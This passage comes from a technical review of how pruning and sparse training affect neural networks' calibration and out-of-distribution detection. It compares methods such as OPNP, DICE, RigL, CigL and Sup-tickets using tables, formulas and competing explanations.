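The sign of f(x) gives the class and its absolute value serves as the confidence. Suppose η = 0.01, d = 50,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier uses only the first feature, its output averages 1 on known inputs of the positive class and 0 on unknown inputs, with a standard deviation of 1, and its error rate is 16%. If it uses all features, the averages are 6 and 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. The error rate drops to 0.7%, but the gap between the average outputs on known and unknown inputs shrinks from 1 standard deviation to 0.4.

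In this model, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights shrinks each weight by the same amount, stopping at zero. The 50,000 weak features are removed first, so the model detects unknown inputs better but loses some accuracy. Real networks do not divide their features so neatly, and pruning by weight size is only loosely similar to the penalty. Still, the model shows how detection can improve while accuracy falls, as happened with RigL.

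Detection also depends on which weights remain. When Cheng and colleagues removed weights at random over repeated rounds, detection got worse. Fine-tuning the pruned network instead of rewinding its weights also gave worse results than the lottery tickets. However, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning* that a network pruned at random before training can match the accuracy of its dense equivalent, depending partly on its size.

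The evidence for text comes from *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022). An intent classifier assigns a user's request to a category, such as "lost bank card", and should reject requests outside its categories. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, and learned a gate for each weight, with a penalty that favours closed gates. They removed the weights whose gates were probably closed, reset the others to their pre-trained values and trained again.

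The main comparison combines pruning with temperature scaling, so it does not isolate the effect of pruning. A second test compares the full and pruned networks using the same score. With the energy score, pruning raised the AUROC from 86.07% to 89.27% on banking requests and from 90.11% to 91.38% on programming questions from Stack Overflow. The standard deviation on the banking data was almost two points, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

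The benefit nearly disappeared for RoBERTa, a related language model. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known banking requests, pruning raised the share of unknown requests rejected from 41.27% to 42.41%, with standard deviations of about four points. Zhou and colleagues do not report how sparse their networks are, so the results are hard to compare with those for images.

### Removing weights from the last layer

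Pruning can also be used purely to improve detection, rather than to save memory. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) ranks weights by their contribution to the output and computes the OOD score using only those that contribute most. *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a related method, OPNP, which removes both the least and the most sensitive weights of the last layer. Neither method retrains the network.

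OPNP measures how strongly the energy score reacts to a small change in each weight. Let h_i be the activation of neuron i in the layer before the output, and p_j the softmax probability of class j. For the weight from neuron i to class j, the gradient of the energy score has the absolute value p_j|h_i|, so its sensitivity over n training images is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_j(x_k)\,|h_i(x_k)|.$$

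A neuron that responds to stripes would have a sensitive weight to "zebra", because it is active on images to which the network gives a high probability of showing a zebra. Its weight to "teapot" would have a sensitivity near zero. The full procedure is:

1. Run the training images through the network and compute M_ij for every weight in the last layer.
2. Set the weights with the lowest and the highest sensitivities to zero.
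3. Average the sensitivities of each neuron's weights over all classes, and remove the neurons with the lowest and highest averages.
4. Compute the energy score with the pruned layer and reject inputs that fall on the wrong side of the threshold.
5. Use the original layer to classify the remaining inputs, so accuracy on them does not change.

Chen, Fu and colleagues argue that weights that hardly matter for known images tend to matter more for unknown ones, so removing them lowers the logits of unknown images more than those of known ones. Measurements of sensitivity on both kinds of image support this. They also remove the most sensitive weights, because these make the output react sharply to small changes, which may harm generalisation. Removing too many of these sensitive weights makes known and unknown images harder to separate, so the method removes only a small share.

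With ImageNet as the known data, the averages over four sets of unknown images were:

| Method | ResNet-50: FPR-95 | ResNet-50: AUROC | Vision Transformer: FPR-95 | Vision Transformer: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.31% | 80.64% | 43.61% | 87.28% |
| Energy | 58.41% | 86.17% | 32.09% | 92.71% |
| DICE | 34.75% | 90.77% | 28.40% | 93.91% |
| OPNP, weights only | 34.00% | 92.83% | 24.49% | 94.20% |
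| OPNP, weights and neurons | 25.93% | 94.20% | 25.19% | 94.16% |

With OPNP, the ResNet-50 accepted less than half the share of unknown images that it accepted with the energy score alone. The Vision Transformer improved much less, and on textures its FPR-95 rose from 33.54% to 38.76%. Gains were also smaller on CIFAR-100 and smaller still on CIFAR-10. Chen, Fu and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 gains were small because the last layer of a ten-class network has fewer redundant weights.

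Keeping the original layer for classification is important. When the ResNet-50 also used the pruned layer to classify, removing the most sensitive 1% of weights lowered its accuracy from 76.13% to 71.60%. Removing the least sensitive 40% lowered it by only about one percentage point.

OPNP computes sensitivities without unknown images, but Chen, Fu and colleagues used 50,000 known and 50,000 unknown images to choose its pruning percentages. An engineer who cannot anticipate the unknown inputs may choose less suitable percentages, although detection improved over a wide range of them.

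### How far the findings conflict

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the tables of Lei and colleagues, the curves of Ayle and colleagues and the RigL results of Cheng and colleagues broadly agree, and none establishes a clear loss of AUROC up to 90% sparsity. However, a chart by Lei and colleagues conflicts with these results, showing sparse networks below dense ones, including on CIFAR-100. Their tables do not compare plain RigL or SET with a dense network on CIFAR-100, so a matched replication would be most useful on that harder task.

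The studies also agree that detection eventually worsens as sparsity increases. As Cheng and colleagues pruned further, the AUROC of their tickets first rose, then fell. They attribute the fall to the removal of important weights along with redundant ones. This fits the sharp loss with RigL and SET at 99% sparsity, where accuracy falls and even the nearest-neighbour score gets worse. The sparsity at which the harm begins probably depends on network size and task difficulty, but no study here varies both.

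The success of DICE and OPNP shows that some connections in the last layer harm detection, but it does not show that a network with 95% of all its weights removed will detect unknown inputs well. The last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 has about two million weights, less than a tenth of the network. Pruning the least sensitive 10% to 30% of them, as Chen, Fu and colleagues recommend, removes only about 1% to 2% of the network's weights and leaves its internal features intact.

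### Accuracy on corrupted images

Findings also conflict on how sparsity affects accuracy on corrupted images. Ayle and colleagues cite *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2021) for the view that suitable compression can improve accuracy on changed data, and *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein and colleagues, 2021) for the opposite view.

In the paper's own experiments on CIFAR-10-C, most pruning methods kept the dense network's accuracy. At the highest severity, lottery tickets were more accurate than the dense ResNet-18 on 17 of 19 corruptions. For example, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 27.8% under Gaussian noise, but fell from 70.0% to 66.5% under fog. (The table's caption labels these values AUROC, but the text describes them as accuracy.) The comparison favours pruning because it uses the best result across several sparsities for each pruned network, but only one dense network.

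A network can become more accurate on corrupted images but worse at detecting unknown ones. Ayle and colleagues used Edge-popup to select the half of a trained dense network's weights that worked best on images with added noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 66.2% to 70.0%, but the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers as unknown fell from 90.3% to 78.0%. When they instead selected weights to give uncertain predictions on OOD images, the AUROC rose to 99.7% and accuracy on corrupted images fell to 64.5%. The dense network was not trained on the noisy or OOD images, so these changes cannot be attributed to sparsity alone.

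## Why sparsity could make a network over-confident

In their 2023 paper, Lei and colleagues explain over-confidence by the way sparse training searches for good weights. Their argument has four premises:

1. A mask closes off most of the directions in which training could move the weights.
2. Training therefore ends in a worse solution than it would with all directions open.
3. Worse solutions give over-confident predictions.
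4. Pruning avoids part of the problem because it starts from a dense network.

Experiments support the claim that sparse training can end in worse solutions. The idea that these solutions make a network over-confident is an inference, and no experiment appears to have tested it directly.

### Closed directions and worse solutions

A fixed mask, by definition, keeps inactive weights at zero whatever their gradients. At 95% sparsity, training can therefore change only one million of a network's 20 million weights. RigL and SET loosen this restriction by letting inactive weights become active later in training.

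In a study that predates RigL, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, examined whether closed directions lead to worse solutions. They produced three versions of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, all with the same mask:

- The pruned network started dense and lost its weights gradually.
- The lottery network trained under the mask from the start, with the dense network's initial values.
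- The scratch network also trained under the mask from the start, but with new random values.

The pruned network lost almost no accuracy at 80% sparsity and still reached 69% at 98%. The other two networks were less accurate. Since the same weights were active in all three, the mask allowed a good solution that training under it did not reach.

Evci and colleagues then measured the training loss along paths through the space of possible weights. The loss fell all the way along a straight path from the scratch network's starting point to the pruned solution. But a straight path from the finished scratch network to the pruned one crossed a barrier about as high as the loss of an untrained network. Searching for curved paths that used only the weights allowed by the mask lowered the barrier but did not remove it. When the curves could use all the weights, the search consistently found paths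 with much lower loss. Evci and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a barrier-free path under the mask does not prove that none exists.

Starting these weights at zero was not the cause. When the same weights started at zero but could change during training, the network reached about 76% accuracy, the same as with ordinary dense training.

These experiments used fixed masks, so they probably overstate the problem for RigL, which was six points more accurate than a fixed random mask on ImageNet at 90% sparsity. Theoretical results are also mixed. *On the Landscape of One-hidden-layer Sparse Networks and Beyond* (2020) proves that some sparse structures have no spurious valleys, which are regions of weight space from which no downhill path leads to the best solution. It also constructs sparse networks that have them.

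The number of closed directions is only part of the explanation, because it also matters which ones are closed. A lottery ticket's mask usually works poorly with new random starting values. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose that the mask no longer matches the low-loss region that the new values lead towards. When they reordered the mask to fit that region, accuracy improved on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even though the reordered mask closes as many directions as the original.

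### From worse solutions to over-confidence

A "worse" solution could have a higher training loss, lower test accuracy or a sharper minimum. Each has different implications for confidence.

A higher training loss by itself suggests lower confidence. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label, so a mean loss of 0.01 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.99, and a mean loss of 0.1 to about 0.90. But a few confident errors could also produce a high loss. If a network assigns the true label a probability of 0.999 on 99% of images and 0.0001 on the rest, its mean loss is about 0.09.

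When an over-confident network's test accuracy falls, its ECE rises only if its confidence falls less. In its series, the Wide-ResNet at 99% sparsity had the fewest open directions and the lowest accuracy, but also the lowest ECE.

The most relevant evidence concerns sharpness, but it comes from dense networks. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they do not. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours flat minima. At each step it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with and without SAM. Average confidence was substantially higher than accuracy with ordinary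 training, but closely matched it with SAM.

Tan and colleagues also explain why. If g is the gradient for one training example and p the probability of its true label, then under a condition on the curvature of the loss, the uphill move reduces this probability to at most

$$\tilde p \le e^{-\rho\lVert g\rVert/2}\,p.$$

They show that minimising the loss at this less confident point has an effect similar to rewarding less extreme probabilities, so SAM discourages high confidence during training. This does not establish that sharp minima cause over-confidence.

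Making a network more confident may even make its minimum look flatter by common measures of sharpness. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that solutions with a low loss and large weights should look flat. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.0099 at 0.99. Granziol found that networks trained with a penalty on large weights had sharper minima but generalised better. Since weight decay also tends to improve calibration, a sharper network may well be better calibrated.

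The sharpness of a minimum could instead affect how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) conjectures that the difference in confidence between correct and incorrect predictions is larger in flat minima, and reports that two methods for finding flat minima made a network's errors easier to detect. If sparse training ends in sharper minima, the main harm might therefore be that confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, rather than that it is too high.

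Lei and colleagues argue that CigL lowers ECE because its random masks help training escape poor minima. But random masks can also act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025), random masks on the classifier's weights slightly improved calibration without much change in accuracy. CigL's lower ECE is therefore consistent with both explanations.

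### The dense start of pruning

Evci and colleagues conjecture that pruning avoids bad minima because it removes directions in weight space slowly. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025), which followed a ResNet-50 on ImageNet as its sparsity rose to 90%, gives this some support. When training started dense, the signs of the surviving weights stabilised early, which guided training towards flatter minima. Networks trained sparse from scratch did not develop stable signs and performed worse.

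*AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) studied training that alternates between dense and sparse phases. The signs of most weights in the final mask settled during an initial dense phase, and most later sign corrections also happened in dense phases. Dense training seems to help give weights the right sign, but these findings are about weights and accuracy, not confidence.

The calibration results fit the argument less well. Lottery tickets train under a fixed mask, yet Chen, Zhang and colleagues found them better calibrated than the dense network at 79% sparsity. This could be because tickets inherit their mask, and sometimes their early weights, from dense training. That would not explain why DPF, which lets removed weights return, had a higher ECE than dense training.

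### Inflated logits

A rival explanation is the size of the logits. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94. Multiplying them by 1.5 raises the confidence to 0.99 and multiplying them by 0.5 lowers it to 0.74, but the predicted class stays the same.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports experiments in which the negative log-likelihood on test images rose after epoch 150. The rise came entirely from misclassified images, while the negative log-likelihood for correctly classified images kept falling. This fits the mechanism that Guo and colleagues proposed for dense networks. The paper adds that training could raise confidence by enlarging the weights, and with them the logits.

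A network with too few weights to fit its training labels has less scope to inflate its logits. If this explanation is right, a sparse network's ECE should stay stable or rise slowly while the network still fits the training data and loses a little test accuracy, then fall once it no longer fits them. The results for the Wide-ResNet are consistent with this, as is the drop in the ResNet-50's ECE beyond 95% sparsity on CIFAR-100. Inflated logits do not explain why removing more weights would raise confidence, as it probably did with SET on CIFAR-100 between 80% and 90% sparsity.

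If sparsity multiplied all logits by 1.5, temperature scaling with T = 1.5 would undo the change. But temperature scaling cannot restore distinctions between classes that the network has lost. Suppose that, for a picture of a wolf, a dense network outputs logits of 4 for "wolf", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", while a sparse network outputs 2.5, 2.5 and 0. The sparse network's "wolf" and "dog" scores stay tied at every temperature. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) likewise argues that, in pruned language models, a single temperature can shift overall confidence but cannot recover distinctions between labels that the model no longer represents.

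*Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) measured both effects in models that answer questions about images. This kind of pruning removes parts of the image representation, not weights, so the numbers do not carry over to sparse networks. One pruning method had an ECE of 0.178 with the unpruned model's temperature. Fitting a new temperature to each pruned model brought every ECE to 0.07 or less. It did not change the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, which was 0.674 for the same method, compared with 0.801 for the unpruned model.

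### Pruning as a regulariser

Pruning may also improve calibration by keeping a network from learning misleading examples. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, separated this effect from that of extra training. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with the schedule used for repeated pruning, but removed no weights. Its test accuracy matched that of pruned networks that kept more than 1% of their weights. Much of the apparent benefit of pruning therefore came from longer training.

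Removing weights had its own effect at high sparsity. At 99.08% sparsity, the VGG-16 had a higher training loss than the dense network but better test accuracy. The effect was clearest when Jin and colleagues gave 15% to 60% of the training images random wrong labels. The dense network fitted wrong labels almost as well as right ones, and its losses on the two differed by only 0.03 to 0.13. For the most accurate pruned network, the difference was 1.38 to 2.97, so it had learned the right labels much better than the wrong ones.

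The study did not measure calibration, but its results suggest that ECE could rise at moderate sparsity, where extra training lowers the loss and may raise confidence. ECE could then fall at higher sparsity, as regularisation outweighs the effect of the extra training. RigL has no repeated rounds of retraining, so only the regularising effect would apply, and its ECE should fall as sparsity grows.

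### Overfitting at intermediate sparsity

Removing weights can also make overfitting worse. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, pruned networks trained on partly wrong labels and found four phases:

1. At low sparsity, accuracy stays close to that of the dense network.
2. Around the sparsity at which the network begins to lose its ability to fit all training labels, test accuracy falls, although training accuracy is still high.
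3. At higher sparsity, the network fits fewer wrong labels, and test accuracy recovers, often well above that of the dense network.
4. With too few weights, both training and test accuracy collapse.

If confidence follows training accuracy, ECE should rise in the second phase and fall in the third. Arora and colleagues found that ECE rose slightly and then fell in lottery tickets trained on noisy labels. Lei and colleagues found a similar curve on CIFAR-100, but they added no label noise, and accuracy was still close to the dense network's when ECE peaked. He and colleagues saw the double descent in accuracy only when they added label noise, so their result may not explain the peak that Lei and colleagues found.

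They also tested whether flat minima explain the recovery at high sparsity. After restoring the removed weights, they continued training at a low learning rate. The networks left their sparse solutions and overfitted severely, and those that had been sparser reached sharper minima. The highly sparse networks had therefore generalised well without being in flat regions of the dense network's loss.

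He and colleagues propose instead that sparsity keeps the weights close to their starting values, which limits how many wrong labels a network can memorise. On MNIST, the weights' distance from their starting values peaked where test accuracy was worst, but the match was weaker on CIFAR-100. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the argument about closed directions, because under it the same restriction on movement reduces overfitting. Lei and colleagues cite the study as evidence that sparsity creates bad minima, but the study's main finding at high sparsity is that the restriction can help.

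### Atypical examples

Average accuracy can hide which images a pruned network gets wrong. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 dense networks and 30 pruned ones at each sparsity. They looked for images on which the most common prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the dense ones. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the results were:

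| Sparsity | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected (of 1,000) | Images with a changed prediction (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by only four percentage points, but predictions changed on about 10% of images. Many of these images were already hard, and a dense network classified only 39.81% of a sample of them correctly. In a study, 85 participants judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others. 44% of the affected images required telling apart closely related classes, compared with 9% of the others.

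Hooker and colleagues measured disagreement, not confidence. If a pruned network stayed just as confident on the images that pruning caused it to misclassify, ECE would rise with sparsity, by up to 0.041 at 90% sparsity in an over-confident network. If its confidence on those images dropped, ECE might not change. The errors would still be mainly on atypical images, which an average calibration error would not show.

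### Hard examples and unknown inputs

Lei and colleagues (2024) add a second argument about unknown inputs. Training data contain no unknown classes, but they do contain hard examples that resemble a class other than their own. Citing earlier work, Lei and colleagues argue that these examples lie near unknown inputs in the network's internal feature space. Lowering confidence on hard examples should then also lower it on unknown inputs.

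Their analysis assumes two classes whose features h(x) each follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution:

$$h(x) \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_1,\Sigma_1)\ \text{for class 1}, \qquad h(x) \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_2,\Sigma_2)\ \text{for class 2}.$$

They call predictions in a small region unreliable if the larger of the two densities exceeds accuracy there by some margin. But a density can't be used as a confidence, because its scale depends on the number of features and their spread. With a single feature and a standard deviation of 0.1, it can reach about 4. With 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, it never exceeds about 10⁻²⁰⁴, so no network could count as over-confident.

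The natural measure of confidence is the probability of a class given the features. Take one feature, two equally common classes centred on −2 and 2, and a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$P(\text{class 2} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4x}}.$$

At x = 0.5 this probability is 0.88, and 88% of known inputs there belong to class 2. A network that has learned the distributions is therefore calibrated even on hard examples. Overlap between classes reduces accuracy, but a network is over-confident only if it has learned the distributions incorrectly.

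Hard examples can serve as proxies for unknown inputs near x = 0, where confidence is about 0.5. But an unknown input at x = 10 gets a confidence of almost exactly 1, even though it is eight standard deviations from the nearest class centre. Unknown inputs can also fall in the middle of a known class, as dogs did in the cat class in the experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues.

The Gaussian assumption doesn't include a mask, so the analysis applies equally to dense networks. The analysis may explain why training on hard examples helps detection, but not why sparsity would harm it. Lei and colleagues again rely on closed directions and spurious minima to explain why sparsity would do so.

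### Experiments that would separate the explanations

No published study appears to have compared these explanations directly. Several experiments could do so:

- **Reopen the closed directions.** Researchers could measure confidence in the three networks of Evci and colleagues, then briefly train the scratch network with all its weights active and restore the mask. If closed directions cause over-confidence, ECE should fall by more than it does after equally long sparse training.
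- **Match the training loss.** Dense and sparse networks could stop training at the same loss. If inflated logits are the main cause, most of the difference in ECE should disappear. Recording the size of the logits at each sparsity would show whether they grow and shrink along with ECE.
- **Fit a temperature to each network.** This would distinguish inflated logits from lost separation, which would remain after scaling.
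- **Vary the wrong labels.** If overfitting to them causes the peak in ECE, cleaning the training labels should shrink it, while adding noise should enlarge it and move it to lower sparsity, as happened to the dip in accuracy.
- **Examine atypical images separately.** The explanation based on atypical examples predicts that excess confidence will be concentrated on images whose predictions change after pruning.

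Kim found in 2026 that sparse and dense networks still differed in which predictions passed a confidence threshold, even as the gap in accuracy approached zero. Lost accuracy therefore cannot explain every change in confidence. Inflated logits, lost separation and ordinary variation between training runs remain possible causes.

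## Remedies that change masks or combine several networks

To lower the calibration error of sparse networks, some training methods add random masks, some average the weights of several networks into one, and others average the predictions of separate networks. All of them can change accuracy as well as confidence, and either change may lower the ECE.

### CigL

Lei and colleagues proposed a remedy in the same 2023 paper that reported over-confidence in sparse training. Their method, CigL (for "Calibrated Rigged Lottery"), uses two masks. The deterministic mask M determines which weights belong to the network. The random mask Z switches some of them off for a single training step. A run proceeds as follows:

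1. Start with a random sparse network at the target sparsity, such as 95%.
2. At fixed intervals, update M as in RigL.
3. At every training step, draw a new Z that switches off each active weight with a probability of about 10%.
4. Compute the loss with the remaining weights, and update only those.
5. Near the end of training, stop changing M but keep drawing Z. After each epoch, add the masked weights to a running average.
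6. Use the average as the final network.

The update in step 4 is

$$W^{(t)} = W^{(t-1)} - \alpha_t\, M \odot Z^{(t)} \odot \nabla L\bigl(M \odot Z^{(t)} \odot W^{(t-1)};\, B_t\bigr),$$

where W⁽ᵗ⁾ stands for the weights after step t, α_t for the learning rate, L for the loss and B_t for the current batch of training examples. With S copies from the last epochs, the final network is

$$W_{\text{CigL}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} M \odot Z^{(s)} \odot W^{(s)}.$$

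The average keeps the target sparsity because M no longer changes. It is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than one trained with RigL. Each weight is zero in about a tenth of the copies, which makes its average about 10% smaller than its usual value. This compensates for having all the weights active at once, since a tenth were missing at each training step.

The random mask is a form of dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting by switching off random parts of a network during training. Lei and colleagues chose a low dropout rate because very sparse networks do not tolerate further removals well. When they applied random masks to already trained Wide-ResNets, accuracy hardly changed at low sparsity but dropped noticeably at 90% sparsity. They concluded that weights depend on the mask they were trained with, which is why CigL averages the masked weights.

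### The Bayesian argument

Lei and colleagues also argue that CigL approximates Bayesian inference. Ordinary training produces one set of weights. Bayesian inference assigns every possible set a probability given the data, called the posterior, and averages the predictions of all of them. Where the predictions of plausible networks differ, the average is less confident. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so variational inference fits a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the posterior.

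The argument is based on a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one feeds the output of one random function into the next, like the layers of a network. Gal and Ghahramani had shown that training with dropout amounts to variational inference in this model. In the extension to CigL, each weight follows a bell curve centred on a learned value if the random mask keeps the weight, or on zero if the mask removes it. The learned values also follow bell curves, and this second level makes the approximation "hierarchical". After several simplifications, the quantity to minimise has the same form as CigL's training loss, an error on the data plus a penalty on squared weights.

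The proof establishes what CigL minimises, but not that the resulting probabilities match how often the network's answers are correct. Even the best distribution in the chosen family may be far from the posterior, and the posterior gives calibrated predictions only if the model's assumptions suit the data. The derivation also lets the width of the bell curves shrink to zero, at which point the second level has no effect.

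To save memory and computation, CigL keeps only the mean of the approximate posterior. Bayesian predictions are usually expected to be less over-confident because they average over plausible networks that may disagree. This reason doesn't apply to CigL, which predicts with a single network, so the case for better calibration depends on the experiments.

### CigL and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10

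Lei and colleagues compared CigL with plain RigL and with RigL plus Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps drawing random masks after training and averages the predictions of several masked networks. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the ECE was as follows, with accuracy in brackets:

| Sparsity | RigL | RigL with Monte Carlo dropout | CigL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0423 (94.02%) | 0.0322 (93.39%) | 0.0356 (94.75%) |
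| 90% | 0.0441 (93.84%) | 0.0200 (93.71%) | 0.0361 (94.56%) |
| 95% | 0.0504 (93.19%) | 0.0121 (92.87%) | 0.0385 (94.20%) |
| 99% | 0.0571 (91.31%) | 0.0528 (89.84%) | 0.0298 (92.42%) |

The paper's abstract reports that CigL reduces ECE by up to 47.8%, which is the result for the network at 99% sparsity. At 80%, 90% and 95% sparsity, the reductions were 16%, 18% and 24%.

Up to 95% sparsity, CigL lowered the ResNet-50's ECE mainly by making it more accurate. At 80% sparsity, accuracy rose by 0.73 percentage points and ECE fell by 0.67 points. If the networks with and without CigL were both over-confident in every bin, each had a mean confidence of about 98.3%. Confidence clearly fell only at 99% sparsity, from 97.0% to 95.4%.

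On CIFAR-100, CigL may even have raised confidence. At 80% sparsity it improved the ResNet-50's accuracy by almost five points, but ECE fell by only 0.0010. On the same assumption, mean confidence must have risen by nearly as much as accuracy. The Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 is a better example of reduced confidence. At 80% sparsity its ECE fell from 0.0319 to 0.0178, and the gain in accuracy explains only about 60% of that drop.

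Between 80% and 95% sparsity, Monte Carlo dropout gave the ResNet-50 a lower ECE than CigL. At 95%, its ECE was less than a third of CigL's, but its accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Monte Carlo dropout also requires a separate forward pass for every random mask, which offsets some of the computation that sparsity saves.

Monte Carlo dropout failed at 99% sparsity. It barely improved the ResNet-50's ECE and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points. In the Wide-ResNet, ECE rose from 0.0150 to 0.1502 and accuracy fell from 83.82% to 77.48%. The rise in ECE was probably due to under-confidence. If the network were over-confident, its mean confidence would be about 92%, well above the 85% of plain RigL, but averaging predictions tends to lower confidence.

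### How much averaging contributes

To separate the two parts of CigL, Lei and colleagues also averaged weights without using random masks. Compared with plain RigL, ECE changed by the following amounts:

| Sparsity | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100: averaging alone | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100: CigL | Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10: averaging alone | Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10: CigL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.0038 | −0.0010 | +0.0060 | −0.0141 |
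| 90% | −0.0098 | −0.0152 | +0.0129 | −0.0113 |
| 95% | −0.0144 | −0.0344 | +0.0149 | −0.0104 |
| 99% | −0.0046 | −0.0269 | +0.0017 | −0.0049 |

In the ResNet-50, averaging alone achieved about two thirds of CigL's improvement in calibration at 90% sparsity, two fifths at 95% and one sixth at 99%. In the Wide-ResNet, it made calibration worse at every sparsity. It did improve accuracy over RigL, so averaging seems to help mainly with accuracy, and the random masks more with calibration.

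Random masks without averaging also had mixed effects. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, weight dropout during training raised ECE at 80% sparsity, hardly changed it at 90% and lowered it slightly at 95%. At 99%, it reduced ECE to 0.0315, close to CigL's 0.0298. Random masks alone can therefore produce most of CigL's calibration improvement at 99% sparsity, but accuracy fell to 89.99%, compared with 92.42% for CigL.

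Lei and colleagues also tested a version that kept the random masks but averaged the saved networks' predictions instead of their weights. At 95% and 99% sparsity, this version had lower accuracy and higher ECE than CigL, despite requiring more computation per input.

They also combined RigL with temperature scaling, label smoothing (training on slightly softened labels), and mixup (training on blends of two images). CigL usually had a lower ECE than any of these combinations. The comparison does not include CigL with a fitted temperature, which would be a useful test because CigL improves accuracy and temperature scaling cannot.

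### Sup-tickets

A year before CigL, *Superposing Many Tickets into One* (Yin, Menkovski and colleagues, 2022) averaged sparse networks with different masks. Its method, Sup-tickets, leaves the first 90% of a sparse training run unchanged. During the last 10%, it repeatedly replaces some of the active weights, raises the learning rate and lowers it again. Each cycle produces a new sparse network, which is added to a running average.

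Because the masks differ, the average has more active weights than any single network. Yin and colleagues therefore remove the smallest weights after each averaging step to restore the target sparsity. As with CigL, the result is one sparse network, and training takes no longer than usual.

Results differ on whether Sup-tickets or CigL is better calibrated. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues found that Sup-tickets lowered ECE by at most 0.0012, while CigL lowered it by 0.0067 to 0.0119. Another group, studying ensembles, found Sup-tickets better calibrated on the same architecture and dataset.

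### Tickets trained on examples of different difficulty

An ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged, helps little if all its members make the same confident mistakes. In *Distributionally Robust Ensemble of Lottery Tickets Towards Calibrated Sparse Network Training*, Sapkota, Wang and colleagues (2023) try to make the members differ by giving them different views of the training data.

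Their ensemble has three members, each with 3% or 5% of the full network's weights. They find these with Edge-popup, which learns only a mask. Sapkota and colleagues call the members tickets. Standard training gives every example the same importance. They instead consider all weightings of the examples within some distance of equal importance, and minimise the loss under the worst of these. If example n has a loss of ℓ_n, the worst weighting is

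$$z_n = \frac{\exp(\ell_n/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\lambda)}.$$

The number λ controls how much extra weight hard examples get. Suppose two images have losses of 0.1 and 2.1. With λ = 1, the harder image counts 7.4 times as much as the easier one. With λ = 10, it counts 1.2 times as much, and with an infinite λ, both count equally. After training, Sapkota and colleagues average the three tickets' logits and apply the softmax to the result.

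The idea is that a ticket trained on hard examples will be more cautious and will offset the over-confidence of the others. The individual tickets on CIFAR-100 partly fit this:

| ResNet-101, 3% of weights per ticket | λ | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | infinite | 68.22% | 14.35% |
| Ticket 2 | 50 | 69.03% | 1.39% |
| Ticket 3 | 500 | 72.86% | 11.96% |
| Ensemble | – | 74.68% | 1.20% |

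Ticket 2 has the smallest λ, so it gives hard examples the most importance, and it is by far the best calibrated. The paper instead describes ticket 3 as the ticket for hard examples, which contradicts its formula. Combining the tickets gave almost six points more accuracy than ticket 2 alone, but only a slightly better ECE.

However, the formula does not explain why ticket 2 is so different. With λ = 50, an image with a loss of 2.1 gets only 4% more weight than one with a loss of 0.1, which should hardly affect training. The losses in the experiments may have been on a different scale, or something other than the weighting may have made the tickets differ.

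Sapkota and colleagues support the method with a theorem about images that show only one of the two typical features of their class, such as a car whose headlights are visible but whose tires are not. Under the theorem's assumptions, giving these images extra importance strengthens the link between the visible feature and the right class. The network then gives less probability to a wrong class suggested by, for example, the background. The theorem does not guarantee calibration, because it does not show that confidence falls by the right amount. They also note that misleading features are only one potential source of over-confidence.

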